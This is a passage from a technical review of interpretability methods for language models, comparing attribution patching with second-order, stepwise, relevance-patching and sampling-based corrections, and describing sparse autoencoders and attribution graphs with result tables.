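Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from curvature at the patched component. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. They correct the estimate with second derivatives. With $\delta=n(x')-n(x)$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, the corrected estimate is

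$$\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

For a large change, they divide the path into steps and correct each one. In the saturated example, a single correction doesn't help, because the second derivative is also zero. Five equal steps from 2 to 0 give an estimated change of −0.8, close to the true −1, because the last two steps start outside the flat region.

The table shows their average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

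| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely helps with facts. A single correction can make the estimate much worse if the change is large, as it did in Pythia.

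In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) propose relevance patching, which keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It takes no more passes than attribution patching. They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 name prompts. The table gives the correlations for a transformer's feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers, and for its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

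| Model | Feed-forward, attribution patching | Feed-forward, relevance patching | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

This is some of the best evidence for LRP because it tests the method against measured effects rather than what looks right to a person. But the correlation was much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The gains were also smaller for attention outputs, where GPT-2 Small did slightly worse. The user still has to choose suitable LRP rules for each kind of model.

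Zhang, Zheng and Wang patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error of attribution patching on that sample, and correct the estimates for all the other neurons by that amount. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. With 256 measurements per layer, the method reduced the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier, and for names in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error of the average effects by 52%.

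### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that a neuron matters may explain little. Sparse autoencoders address this by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments on matching verbs to their subjects, about 100 such features accounted for most of the performance of the small model Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. However, an autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, and removing the part it had missed in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features left out something important.

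Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how features lead to a language model's answer. Each node is a feature active on a given prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. To calculate the arrows, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with an approximation made of interpretable features and hold the attention weights fixed. This makes the effects between features linear, which avoids saturation within the graph. Because the graph is an exact description of this substitute model, it is accurate for the original only to the extent that the two work in the same way.

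The researchers acknowledge that a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and leaves out features whose inactivity affected the answer. To check whether an arrow reflects a real effect, a user still has to change the feature in the original model and observe the answer. Zhang and Wang add that when researchers apply attribution patching to sparse autoencoder features, the autoencoder introduces another source of curvature. They leave measuring the resulting error to future work.
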